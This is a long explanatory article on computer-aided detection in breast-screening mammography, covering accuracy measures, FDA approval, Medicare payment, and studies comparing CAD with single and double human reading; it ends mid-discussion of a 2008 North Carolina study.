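# What computer-aided detection in radiology teaches about AI second opinions

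## What is computer-aided detection, and how is its effect measured?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image and leaves the decision to a human reader. The reader is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, though in some countries trained radiographers do the same work. Manufacturers have built CAD for chest X-rays and for scans of the lung and colon, but most of the evidence comes from breast screening. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the first CAD system for breast screening in 1998, and most American mammography later used CAD. It is therefore an early, very large case of AI giving professionals a second opinion.

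### The screening task

Screening mammography takes X-ray images of the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancer while treatment is more likely to work. A standard examination gives the reader four images, two views of each breast. England invites women every three years from the age of 50 up to 71. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 9.0 cancers per 1,000. In the United States, *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2016) counted 5.1 per 1,000 across 1.68 million examinations. England's rate is probably higher partly because a longer gap between examinations lets more cancers grow to a visible size. At either rate, more than 99 in 100 examinations find no cancer.

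Most screening readers in *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences* reported that their national guidelines call for more than 5,000 cases a year, or about 100 women and 400 images a week. At five cancers per 1,000 women, such a reader would see one about every two weeks. The American minimum is 480 cases a year, according to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), and a radiologist who read no more than that would see two or three cancers a year.

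Readers miss some cancers on screening mammograms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews in which 16% to 27% of interval cancer cases showed some abnormality on the earlier films. In some of these cases the reader never noticed the abnormality, and in others the reader noticed it but judged it harmless. A mark on the image can plainly help a reader who overlooked the abnormality, but it is much less clear that it can help one who has already looked at the spot and dismissed it.

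### How the software places its prompts

A prompt is a mark that the software places on an image to draw the reader's attention. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes how one film-era system, Second Look, produced prompts. A laser scanner turned each film into a digital image, and the program ran two searches on it.

The program searched for microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that can accompany cancer, and for masses. To find microcalcifications, it used a filter to intensify small bright spots, then separated each spot from its background by comparing it with the brightness nearby. It kept the spots whose shapes were typical of malignant tissue and grouped them into clusters of more than three, each within 3 millimetres of another. To find masses, it used a coarser version of the image, picked out bright, roughly round regions, and compared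 their size and shape with reference values. Finally, it assessed all the candidates from a woman's images together and kept those most likely to be malignant. The radiologist received a paper printout with rectangles around the clusters and ellipses around the masses.

Under the instructions, the radiologist first read the films in the ordinary way, decided whether the woman needed further tests, and only then turned to the printout and looked again at the marked places. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of these tools, quotes a companion rule from the 1998 device labelling that a reader should not drop a suspicious finding because the software failed to mark it. If readers obey both rules and their first reading stays as careful as before, the software can add recalls but cannot prevent any. In theory, then, the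 worst CAD can do is waste time and cause some healthy women to be recalled.

CAD produces many prompts. Alberdi and colleagues give an average of 2.06 per case in one study of the R2 ImageChecker, then the market leader, and a reported sensitivity of up to 90%. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* found 2.8 per case in a test series of 120. If the lower figure held in routine screening, the software would produce about 2,060 prompts for every thousand women, of whom five would have cancer. Even if it marked all five cancers in both views, only ten prompts would point at a cancer, and the reader would have to dismiss roughly 2,050 others.

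### What the measures count

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women, 50 have cancer. A reader flags 84% of the women with cancer and clears 90% of those without it.

| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| No cancer | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| All women | 1,037 | 8,963 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the reading flags, here 42 of 50, or 84%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the reading clears, here 8,955 of 9,950, or 90%. The recall rate is the share of all screened people the programme calls back for further tests, here 10.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 42 of 1,037, so about 4% of the recalled women have cancer and the other 96% go through worry and extra tests without having it. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found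 per 1,000 women screened, here 4.2. These figures are close to those in American practice, where the 2016 benchmarks were 86.9% for sensitivity, 88.9% for specificity, 11.6% for the recall rate and 4.4% for positive predictive value.

One percentage point of specificity represents about 100 healthy women, while one percentage point of sensitivity represents half a cancer case. A tool that raised sensitivity and lowered specificity by two percentage points each would find one more cancer and recall 199 more healthy women. Whether that is a good trade depends on how one values an earlier diagnosis against needless tests, which accuracy statistics don't measure.

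The same imbalance makes sensitivity hard to measure. In the example, sensitivity is estimated from 50 women, so its 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Specificity is estimated from 9,950 women and has a margin of about 0.6 points. A study of this size would detect a modest rise in false alarms but could easily miss a real increase in cancers found.

On the day of screening, nobody knows which eight women the reader wrongly cleared. Researchers have to wait, often for a year, to see which of the cleared women develop cancer. Their count will include new tumours as well as missed ones, because both can appear between screenings, as the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Post-screen cancer detection rate* explains. A longer wait adds more new tumours, so a sensitivity figure based on three years of follow-up is not directly comparable with one based on a single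 year. The cancer detection rate is convenient because it needs no such wait, but it leaves out missed cancers, rises when the women screened are at higher risk, and includes slow-growing tumours that might never have caused harm.

All these figures also depend on how readily a reader recalls patients. A reader who recalled everybody would have 100% sensitivity. To account for this, researchers use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Readers rate each case for suspicion, say from 0 to 100, and researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off, then plot sensitivity against the false-alarm share (one minus specificity). The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without, with ties counting half. The area is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. If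 CAD only makes readers more willing to recall patients, they move along the same curve and the area does not change. It grows only if they get better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

A patient's result, however, depends on the one cut-off their reader uses. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), therefore recommends reporting a summary of the ROC curve together with sensitivity and specificity based on readers' explicit decisions to recall or not.

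The guidance also allows laboratory tests on sets of old cases with extra cancers added, because a trial in routine practice can require an impractical number of patients. The FDA cautions that the added cancers will probably change how readers perform. In one British test that Alberdi and colleagues describe, one in three cases (60 of 180) was a cancer, compared with one in 200 in American screening. An improvement in such a test is fairly weak evidence of an improvement in the clinic.

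### Second readers, human and software

The traditional safeguard against a missed cancer is double reading, in which two readers interpret the same images independently. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel may arbitrate. Two readers together flag more women than one does, so double reading on its own raises the recall rate. In the studies that *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reviews, double reading with arbitration or a consensus meeting had a lower recall rate than single reading.

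*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that at least one of two radiologists noticed something in 6.3% of 22,673 mammograms. A consensus conference dismissed about half of those and recalled 3.1% of the women, and the programme found 5.07 cancers per 1,000. This matches the American detection rate with roughly a quarter of the American recalls. The comparison is rough because the women differ in age and in the spacing of their examinations, but the gap in recalls is wide.

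The second reader has a smaller effect on the number of cancers found. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that, in a Spanish programme of 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, or one extra cancer for about 2,600 extra readings. There is also some dispute about how much the extra cancers matter. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* discusses English data in which the cancers that only the second reader caught were smaller and of lower grade, and some of them might never have harmed the woman. The second opinion is also not always independent in practice, because British reporting systems allow the second reader to look up the first reader's decision, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes.

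Double reading is standard in Europe, where guidelines suggest it, but in the United States one reader is the norm. The FDA acknowledged in its 2002 summary that a second reader raises sensitivity by 5–15% and that few American practices used one. The most likely reasons are cost and staffing. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, call double reading an economic burden even for programmes that have it. England eased the burden by training radiographers to read mammograms, which gave the service enough capacity for two readers per mammogram, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016). Chen, Gale and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, point out that American radiologists typically read fewer cases a year than British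 ones and recall more of them.

Software can enter this process at several points, and a result for one role does not carry over to another.

- **Prompts after an unaided reading.** This is the original use of CAD. The reader commits to an opinion, then sees the marks.
- **Prompts from the start.** The marks are available throughout the reading. This can save time, but the reader never forms an opinion without them.
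- **Independent second reader.** The software gives its own verdict on the whole case, and arbitration handles any disagreement with the human. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI system as an independent reader on 600 British cases.
- **Triage.** The software sorts cases before anyone reads them, for instance by sending the riskiest to two readers and the rest to one. The FDA also uses the word for software that picks out normal cases which no clinician then needs to read.
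- **Alert after clearance.** Nothing appears unless the reader clears a case that the software rates as highly suspicious. The reader then looks again.

The FDA also distinguishes detection software, which only directs attention to parts of an image, from diagnostic software, which adds an assessment such as the probability that a lump is malignant.

### Terms for over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own. For example, a driver may follow the satellite navigation past a sign saying that the road is closed. Complacency is checking less because one expects the machine to catch problems, as when a reader skims the edges of an image because the software will cover them. These habits can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reader clears a woman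 she would have recalled unaided because the software left a cancer unmarked. A commission error is acting on a machine's incorrect flag or advice, such as recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless fold of tissue.

An omission error can happen because the reader did not search the unmarked area properly (complacency), or because she saw something doubtful there and dismissed it when there was no prompt (automation bias). Alberdi and colleagues consider both explanations plausible for CAD. They also report the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the term "complacency" blames the operator when the problem is often the tool.

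Some reliance is also sensible. Suppose a reader thinks an area has a 10% chance of being cancer. Second Look marked 85% of cancers in one of its approval studies, and suppose it also marks 40% of harmless areas that look this suspicious. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cancer if no prompt appears is (0.10 × 0.15) ÷ (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.60), or just under 3%. A reader who followed the label's instructions and ignored the missing prompt would lose useful information. But this calculation assumes that the software finds doubtful cancers as easily as obvious ones. If it does worse on them, the missing prompt deserves less weight than the reader is likely to give it.

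## Why was the software adopted so widely?

American clinics adopted CAD for two main reasons. Early studies appeared to show that it caught cancers radiologists had missed, and from 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid extra each time a clinic used it. The payment probably mattered more, because the first system had been on sale since 1998 and few clinics had used it before the payments began.

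### From missed cancers to FDA approval

When screening finds a cancer, doctors can check whether it was already visible on the woman's previous mammogram. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) did this for 427 women from 13 facilities. With hindsight, the cancer was visible on 67% of the earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists then reviewed those mammograms blind and judged that 115 had warranted a recall. A CAD system marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%.

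The paper estimated that the original radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and that prompts could have cut this figure by 77%, leaving about 5% missed. It added that this need not mean more recalls, because 14 radiologists had recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed CAD and 7.6% afterwards. But the recall rates came from everyday practice, while the 77% came from old films on which no radiologist had acted on a prompt. The recall rate would also be likely to stay steady if the radiologists were ignoring nearly all the prompts.

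The FDA approved the first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998, six months after receiving the application, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that in studies the device helped radiologists detect almost 88 in 100 cancers, up from about 80.

In May 2000, according to beudamed's *P970058 S007*, the FDA approved new efficacy labelling that allowed the manufacturer to make a larger claim. It said that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, the ImageChecker could help detect another 30,500 early. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more modest replacement, reproduced in beudamed's *P970058 S012*, which claimed earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

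Both claims were about what could happen, but publicity sometimes left out that qualification. In 2004 the Radiological Society of North America issued a press release titled *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*. Its main result was that the software, run on old mammograms, had marked 71% of the cancers that readers had missed.

### Medicare payment

Approval alone did not lead to wide use. In 2001 radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). But Congress had already passed a law, in late 2000, that required Medicare to pay an extra $15 per examination for software that analysed a digitised film, as AuntMinnie reported in *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*.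 That rate applied from April to December 2001, and from 2002 Medicare paid for CAD under its general fee schedule.

From March 2003, Medicare's fee for CAD was $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The fee included $15.82 for equipment and other technical costs and $3.31 for the radiologist's work. A clinic that used CAD on 10,000 Medicare patients a year would have received about $191,000, whether or not the software found any extra cancers. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

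The timing suggests that the payment drove the spread but doesn't prove it. Clinics were also moving from film to digital mammography in those years, which made CAD easier to install because nobody had to scan films. Still, researchers who studied the spread attributed most of it to the payment. *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage* (2010) linked coverage to rapid uptake and examined how lobbying had helped to win that coverage. Its lead author, Joshua Fenton, told Health Imaging that use "skyrocketed" after Congress acted, despite doubts about whether CAD was safe and effective in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes the motive for the payment more sympathetically, as an attempt to help after low fees had left too few radiologists willing to read mammograms.

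Lehman and colleagues estimated that by 2015 CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. Medicare's fee had fallen to roughly $7 per examination, but many private insurers paid over $20.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017. Just over a year earlier, Lehman and colleagues had found no benefit in routine practice and questioned the payment, but the official reason was that CAD had become so common. CPT Assistant's *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017) explains that the American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes, was merging the codes for pairs of procedures that doctors performed together at least 75% of the time. The association's *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016) described mammography with CAD as "the current standard of care".

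A clinic no longer earns more from Medicare by using CAD. Medicare's payment rule in the Federal Register (2016) added the value of the radiologist's CAD work to the fee for the mammogram itself. When a commenter objected that the law of 2000 required a separate payment, Medicare replied that the requirement had covered only the last nine months of 2001. The total fee for a screening examination, including any CAD payment, fell after the change, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*. Mammography and CAD still shared billing codes in 2026, when *Breast Imaging* (2026), a billing guide from the manufacturer Hologic, listed mammography as "including computer-aided detection (CAD) when performed".

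### Studies that recorded a decision before and after the prompts

Several teams tested CAD on current patients because studies of old films can't show what a radiologist will do with prompts in the clinic. They used a design called sequential reading, in which the radiologist reads the mammogram and records a decision, then looks at the prompts and records a second decision. The researchers credit the software with any cancers detected only at the second decision.

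Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published the best-known of these studies in 2001, covering 12,860 examinations at a breast centre in Plano, Texas. Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* reported the results when Freer presented them. The radiologists found 41 cancers before seeing the prompts and another eight, all early-stage, afterwards. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, meaning about 154 more women were recalled, or 19 for each extra cancer found. Freer called CAD a "technologic leap" but said other centres needed to repeat the work.

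*Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) used the same design on 21,349 examinations and found a smaller gain. The radiologists found 105 cancers unprompted and another eight with prompts, an increase of 7.6%. The recall rate rose from 9.84% to 10.77%, or 199 more women. For each extra cancer found, there were about 25 additional recalls and two or three additional biopsies.

Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson (2005), in *Computer-aided Detection in the United Kingdom National Breast Screening Programme*, found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity by only 1.3% among 6,111 women and increased recalls by about 6%. A second human reader raised sensitivity by 8.2%.

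Some of this spread is due to chance. The two American results each rest on eight cancers, and a count of eight has a 95% confidence interval of about three to 16. Freer and Ulissey's 20% is therefore compatible with a true figure between 8% and 38%, and Morton and colleagues' 7.6% is compatible with one between 3% and 15%.

### Why these studies could not show harm

None of these studies could have found that CAD made radiologists worse. Under the labelling rules, prompts can add recalls to the recorded decision but cannot cancel any, so the number of cancers found can only stay the same or go up. Even randomly placed prompts would probably produce a small gain, since a radiologist who looks at a mammogram twice will sometimes notice something new.

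The first reading may also be a poor baseline for how the radiologist would perform without CAD, because she knows that prompts are coming. If she searches a little less carefully, she will miss some cancers that she would normally have found, and those that the software then points out will count as its finds. A sequential study can't measure this loss because it has no separate group of mammograms read in a clinic without the software.

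In the same hypothetical group of 10,000 women, a radiologist without CAD finds 42 of 50 cancers. After the clinic installs CAD, she relies on it a little and finds only 37 on her first reading. The software marks nine of the 13 she missed. She accepts four of these marks and dismisses five.

| | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No CAD in the clinic | 42 of 50 | 84% |
| First reading, with prompts to follow | 37 of 50 | 74% |
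| After the prompts | 41 of 50 | 82% |

A sequential study records only the last two rows. It would report that CAD had increased the number of cancers found by 11%, from 37 to 41, even though the radiologist now finds one fewer than before the clinic bought the software. The true effect is the gain from the prompts minus the loss in the first reading, here eight percentage points minus ten. The study measures only the gain, so its result is correct only if the loss is zero.

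A little carelessness could cancel out the published gains. If the radiologists in the study by Morton and colleagues had missed nine cancers in 21,349 examinations because they expected help, CAD would have done net harm and the published results would look exactly the same. This doesn't show that it happened. The results could even understate CAD's benefit, because radiologists who know that researchers are comparing them with a computer may read more carefully than usual and leave fewer cancers for the prompts to catch.

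The studies also did not count every missed cancer. Morton and colleagues reported that the radiologists had detected 92.9% of cancers before seeing the prompts, but this was a percentage of the 113 cancers that the radiologists found with or without help. It excludes cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed, so it is higher than true sensitivity.

### The case for the design

The advantage of sequential reading is that the same radiologist reads each mammogram first without CAD and then with it, so differences between radiologists or patients can't explain the result. When researchers compare clinics that have CAD with clinics that don't, one group may have more experienced readers or women at higher risk. Those differences can easily outweigh an effect of less than one cancer per thousand women.

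Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, defends the design on these grounds and argues that comparing separate groups understates the benefit of CAD. In his example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women are diagnosed after a clear mammogram, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then finds 100 additional cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening. The centre now finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises only to 900 ÷ 1,100, or 81.8%. The rise looks small because such cancers weren't counted as missed before the centre used CAD. They had not yet caused symptoms, so the follow-up recorded the women as healthy.

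Levman is right about sensitivity, but his objection applies much less to the cancer detection rate, which would rise by the full 12.5% in his example. He recommends that measure himself, though only for the first round of screening with CAD, because finding cancers earlier leaves fewer to find in later rounds. Lehman and colleagues found the same detection rate with and without CAD in routine American practice.

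A sequential study is a fair test of whether radiologists should look at the prompts after they finish reading. But a clinic deciding whether to buy CAD needs to know how many cancers its radiologists will find with the software compared with how many they find now.

### Why marking a cancer is not the same as finding it

The software's sensitivity was the most impressive number in the early studies, but it was a poor guide to how radiologists would perform with the software. Part of the reason is that high sensitivity adds little if the software mostly marks cancers that are easy to see. In the study by Morton and colleagues, the software marked 86 of the 113 cancers, or 76%, but the radiologists had already found at least 78 of those 86.

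Burhenne avoided this problem by testing only cancers that radiologists had missed, but the method for choosing them created another. A missed cancer counted only if a panel later agreed that it looked suspicious enough for a recall, and those are probably the easiest missed cancers for software to mark. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) shows how many cancers this kind of selection can exclude. Three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that the original readers had passed as normal or benign, all from women later diagnosed with cancer. They recommended further tests in 313 cases, but the area that worried them precisely matched the later cancer in only 177, and the study counted only those as missed cancers.

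The radiologist also has to believe the prompt, although almost all prompts are false. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would find only about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. On a test set with many cancers, a prompt is much more likely to be right, so the radiologist has better reason to take it seriously.

In the British study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, single readers missed cancers 12 times. The software marked nine of the 12, or 75%, almost the same share as in Burhenne's test. But the readers dismissed seven of those nine prompts, so they recovered two cancers rather than the nine expected from Burhenne's reasoning.

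In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) tested the ImageChecker in the laboratory with British radiologists and radiographers. Their first experiment found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity with and without prompts. They concluded that they had not made the case for CAD in the national screening programme, but allowed that prompts might have an effect in routine use that an experiment could not detect.

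## What did the software do to sensitivity, specificity and recall?

In large studies of routine American practice, CAD did not measurably improve accuracy, and in some the recall rate rose. In an English trial, however, one reader with CAD found as many cancers as two readers without it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the American studies mostly compared CAD with a single unaided reader, while the English trial compared it with two.

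### Seven American facilities before and after CAD

The best-known American study, led by Joshua Fenton, appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in April 2007. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reported the results and the reaction. Fenton's team used records that link mammograms to cancer registries, so it could count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found. The records covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed CAD in that period, and all seven chose the ImageChecker.

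At those seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the rise was not statistically significant. If CAD had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in three.

| Per 1,000 mammograms | Before CAD | After CAD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 101 | 132 | +31 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 | +2.9 |
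| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 | +0.05 |

Taken literally, the table implies about 600 more recalls for each extra cancer detected. Fenton's team gave a lower estimate of 157 recalls and 15 biopsies. Their figures follow if the 3.6-point rise in sensitivity was real and applied to about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, giving 0.2 extra cancers per 1,000. The detection rate rose by less because cancer was slightly rarer among the women screened after installation. Both estimates are very rough, since the true gain could be zero, but even 157 is far more than the 19 and 25 recalls per extra cancer in the American sequential-reading studies.

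The radiologists may have become more willing to recall women without getting better at telling cancer from normal tissue. A standard model assumes that suspicion ratings for healthy women and for women with cancer follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that model, both pairs of figures imply an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93 or 0.94.

Fenton's own ROC analysis, which used all 43 facilities, was less favourable to CAD. The area under the curve was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without. This estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment, because the women at the 36 facilities that never installed CAD were older and had denser breasts, and their radiologists had more experience. The drop in specificity is better evidence, since it occurred within the same facilities while their patients and staff stayed much the same. It was also too large to be a return to the average.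 The seven facilities' recall rate rose from 10.1% before they installed CAD to 13.2% afterwards, well past the 11.2% at the other 36.

### The objections, and what larger studies found

Critics pointed out that the evidence on sensitivity was limited. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram at one of the seven facilities after it installed CAD, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in that group ran from 77% to 89%. The data were consistent with anything from a small loss to a large gain. Fenton's team acknowledged this and estimated that a study with enough statistical power would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

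They also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. Yee (2008) reported in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that those radiologists had read an average of only 821 examinations with it. In reply, Fenton told Ridley that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that "a learning curve that lasts 18 months is important in its own right". The results changed little when the team left out the first three months at each facility, and the team found no sign that the effect faded with time.

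The objection that facilities were not randomly assigned to use CAD was harder to answer. Andy Smith of Hologic, which owned the ImageChecker's manufacturer, told Ridley that the study needed two identical groups of women. The before-and-after comparison deals with part of this problem, but it can't rule out the effect of other changes at a clinic around the time it installed the software.

A 2004 University of Pittsburgh study had already avoided some of these difficulties by following 24 radiologists in one academic practice as it introduced CAD. Across 115,571 mammograms, the recall rate was 11.39% without the software and 11.40% with it. The detection rate was 3.49 cancers per 1,000 without it and 3.55 with it. The confidence interval for the change in detection ran from an 11% fall to a 19% rise, so a worthwhile gain remained possible.

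Defenders of CAD thought they saw such a gain among less busy radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, described a reanalysis in which low-volume readers found nearly 20% more cancers with CAD, while the busiest readers found fewer. The drop among the busiest readers could easily have been due to chance. The gain among low-volume readers may be real, but it came from splitting up a study that showed no overall effect, and differences found this way often fail to recur.

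Fenton's team then repeated its study on a much larger scale. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, published in 2011, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. Of 90 facilities in seven states, 25 had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, radiologists had used CAD to read the mammograms of 1,013 women with cancer, more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

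The harm was much smaller in this study. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, or five extra recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 31 in the earlier study. Sensitivity showed no clear improvement. The odds that a reader flags a cancer with CAD, divided by the odds without it, gave an odds ratio of 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.33, where 1 means no difference. For a radiologist who finds 84% of cancers unaided, that interval corresponds to a sensitivity with CAD of between 81.5% and 87.5%. The odds ratio for finding a cancer at all was 1.01, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011).

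The larger study is only partly independent confirmation of the first, because it drew on the same network of registries and included the first study's states and years. It also assumed that a facility used CAD on every mammogram once it had the software. All the images were on film, and scanning film adds noise that could make the prompts worse.

Lehman and colleagues avoided the objection about film by studying 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. A total of 271 radiologists had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without it.

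| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 |

None of these differences was significant. Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD to allow for learning, and the results did not change. They also did not find the extra recalls seen in earlier studies. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have become used to dismissing its prompts, but we can't tell which from the figures.

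The study found no significant difference in sensitivity, but it was large enough to make a big improvement from CAD unlikely. After adjustment for the women's age, race and screening history, the odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD versus without it was 0.81, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.10. If unaided readers find 87.3% of cancers, readers with CAD would find between 80.5% and 88.3%. That is a loss of up to seven percentage points or a gain of at most one, far short of the 20% improvement that CAD's supporters had hoped for.

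The interval accounts for chance but not for unmeasured differences between the two groups, which can affect the results considerably. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women whose last mammogram was about a year earlier and 88% for women who had waited about two years, probably because their tumours had longer to grow. In the digital study, 73% of the CAD examinations followed a mammogram from the year before, compared with 58% of those without CAD. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for everything. They note that radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult cases, which would make CAD look worse than it was.

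The lack of a demonstrated accuracy gain from CAD in ordinary American practice is a firm finding, even though no American study assigned CAD at random. CAD showed no clear benefit in a single academic practice, in facilities before and after installation, or in a comparison across digital clinics. A hidden difference could plausibly have cancelled a real benefit in one of these comparisons, but it is unlikely that this happened in all three.

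### More cancers confined to the milk ducts

CAD may still have changed which cancers radiologists found. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Some cases turn into invasive cancer, while others would never cause harm. After the seven facilities in Fenton's study adopted CAD, radiologists found more DCIS (1.57 cases per 1,000 mammograms, up from 1.17) and less invasive cancer (2.63, down from 2.98). Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the rise in DCIS as a share of all cancers was just barely significant.

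Lehman and colleagues found the same pattern in digital images. Radiologists detected 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 with CAD and 0.9 without, a significant difference, but about the same number of invasive cancers (2.9 and 3.0). This fits the fact that DCIS often appears as microcalcifications, which CAD detects best. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) cites a review in which CAD marked 98–99% of malignant microcalcifications but only 75–89% of other signs of cancer, and in some cases as few as 50%. But only 15–20% of the cancers that screening detects appear as microcalcifications.

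The sharpest disagreement over the 2007 study was about whether finding more DCIS is a benefit. The radiologist Stephen Feig told Ridley that most DCIS found by mammography progresses to invasive disease, so finding more of it meant catching cancer sooner. Fenton answered that many of these growths may develop so slowly that nobody would ever have diagnosed them, and that regular screening might catch others at an early invasive stage without CAD. If Feig is right, CAD brought a real improvement even though the detection rate did not change, but Fenton's account implies that some of the women received treatment they did not need.

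One way to test this is to see whether clinics with CAD find invasive cancers earlier. The 2011 study found no significant difference in the share of invasive cancers that were at stage I or no larger than 15 millimetres, according to MDedge. But *Interpretation time for screening mammography* reports that a later study by Fenton's group found more DCIS and earlier detection of invasive cancer with CAD. That study followed 163,099 women on Medicare who had 409,459 mammograms between 2001 and 2006, according to Health Imaging.

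The Medicare result is the best American evidence that CAD helped some women. But these women were older, so a slow-growing tumour was less likely to harm them within their lifetime. Finding more slow-growing invasive tumours would also make the average stage look earlier without saving anyone. Data on deaths from breast cancer would resolve whether CAD helped, but none of these studies measured them.

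### CAD against a second human reader

In England, where two readers were already standard, the practical question was whether CAD could replace one of them. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led a trial, CADET II, to test this. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that her team randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, a single reader with CAD, or both methods, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Almost every woman's films went through both, so the main comparison was between two ways of reading the same mammograms, and differences between women could not affect it.

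Among the women whose films were read both ways, two readers found 199 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for two readers and 3.9% for one reader with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference of five women per 1,000. Disagreements between the two readers went to arbitration, according to NEJM Clinician.

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. 170 cancers were found by both, while CAD with one reader found another 28 and double reading another 29. The pathology of the tumours found by only one method did not differ significantly between the two methods, so there was no sign that the reader with CAD was finding less serious cancers.

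The trial's sensitivities, 87.2% for CAD and 87.7% for double reading, are not comparable with the American figures. The denominator was 227 cancers, the number that at least one method found (170 + 28 + 29), so it leaves out cancers that both missed, as the figure from Morton and colleagues did. Azavedo and colleagues say that incomplete follow-up probably inflated the estimates. They also point out that every reader had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year, so the result may not apply to less experienced readers. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran about seven points in either direction, so the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

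Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina reported a similar replacement in the same year. It used double reading until 2003, then switched to one reader with CAD. *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms* (Gromet, 2008) covers 231,221 mammograms from before and after the switch. The same nine radiologists were the first readers in double reading and the single readers with CAD. They were very experienced, averaging more than 9,500 examinations a year. Yee gives the results.

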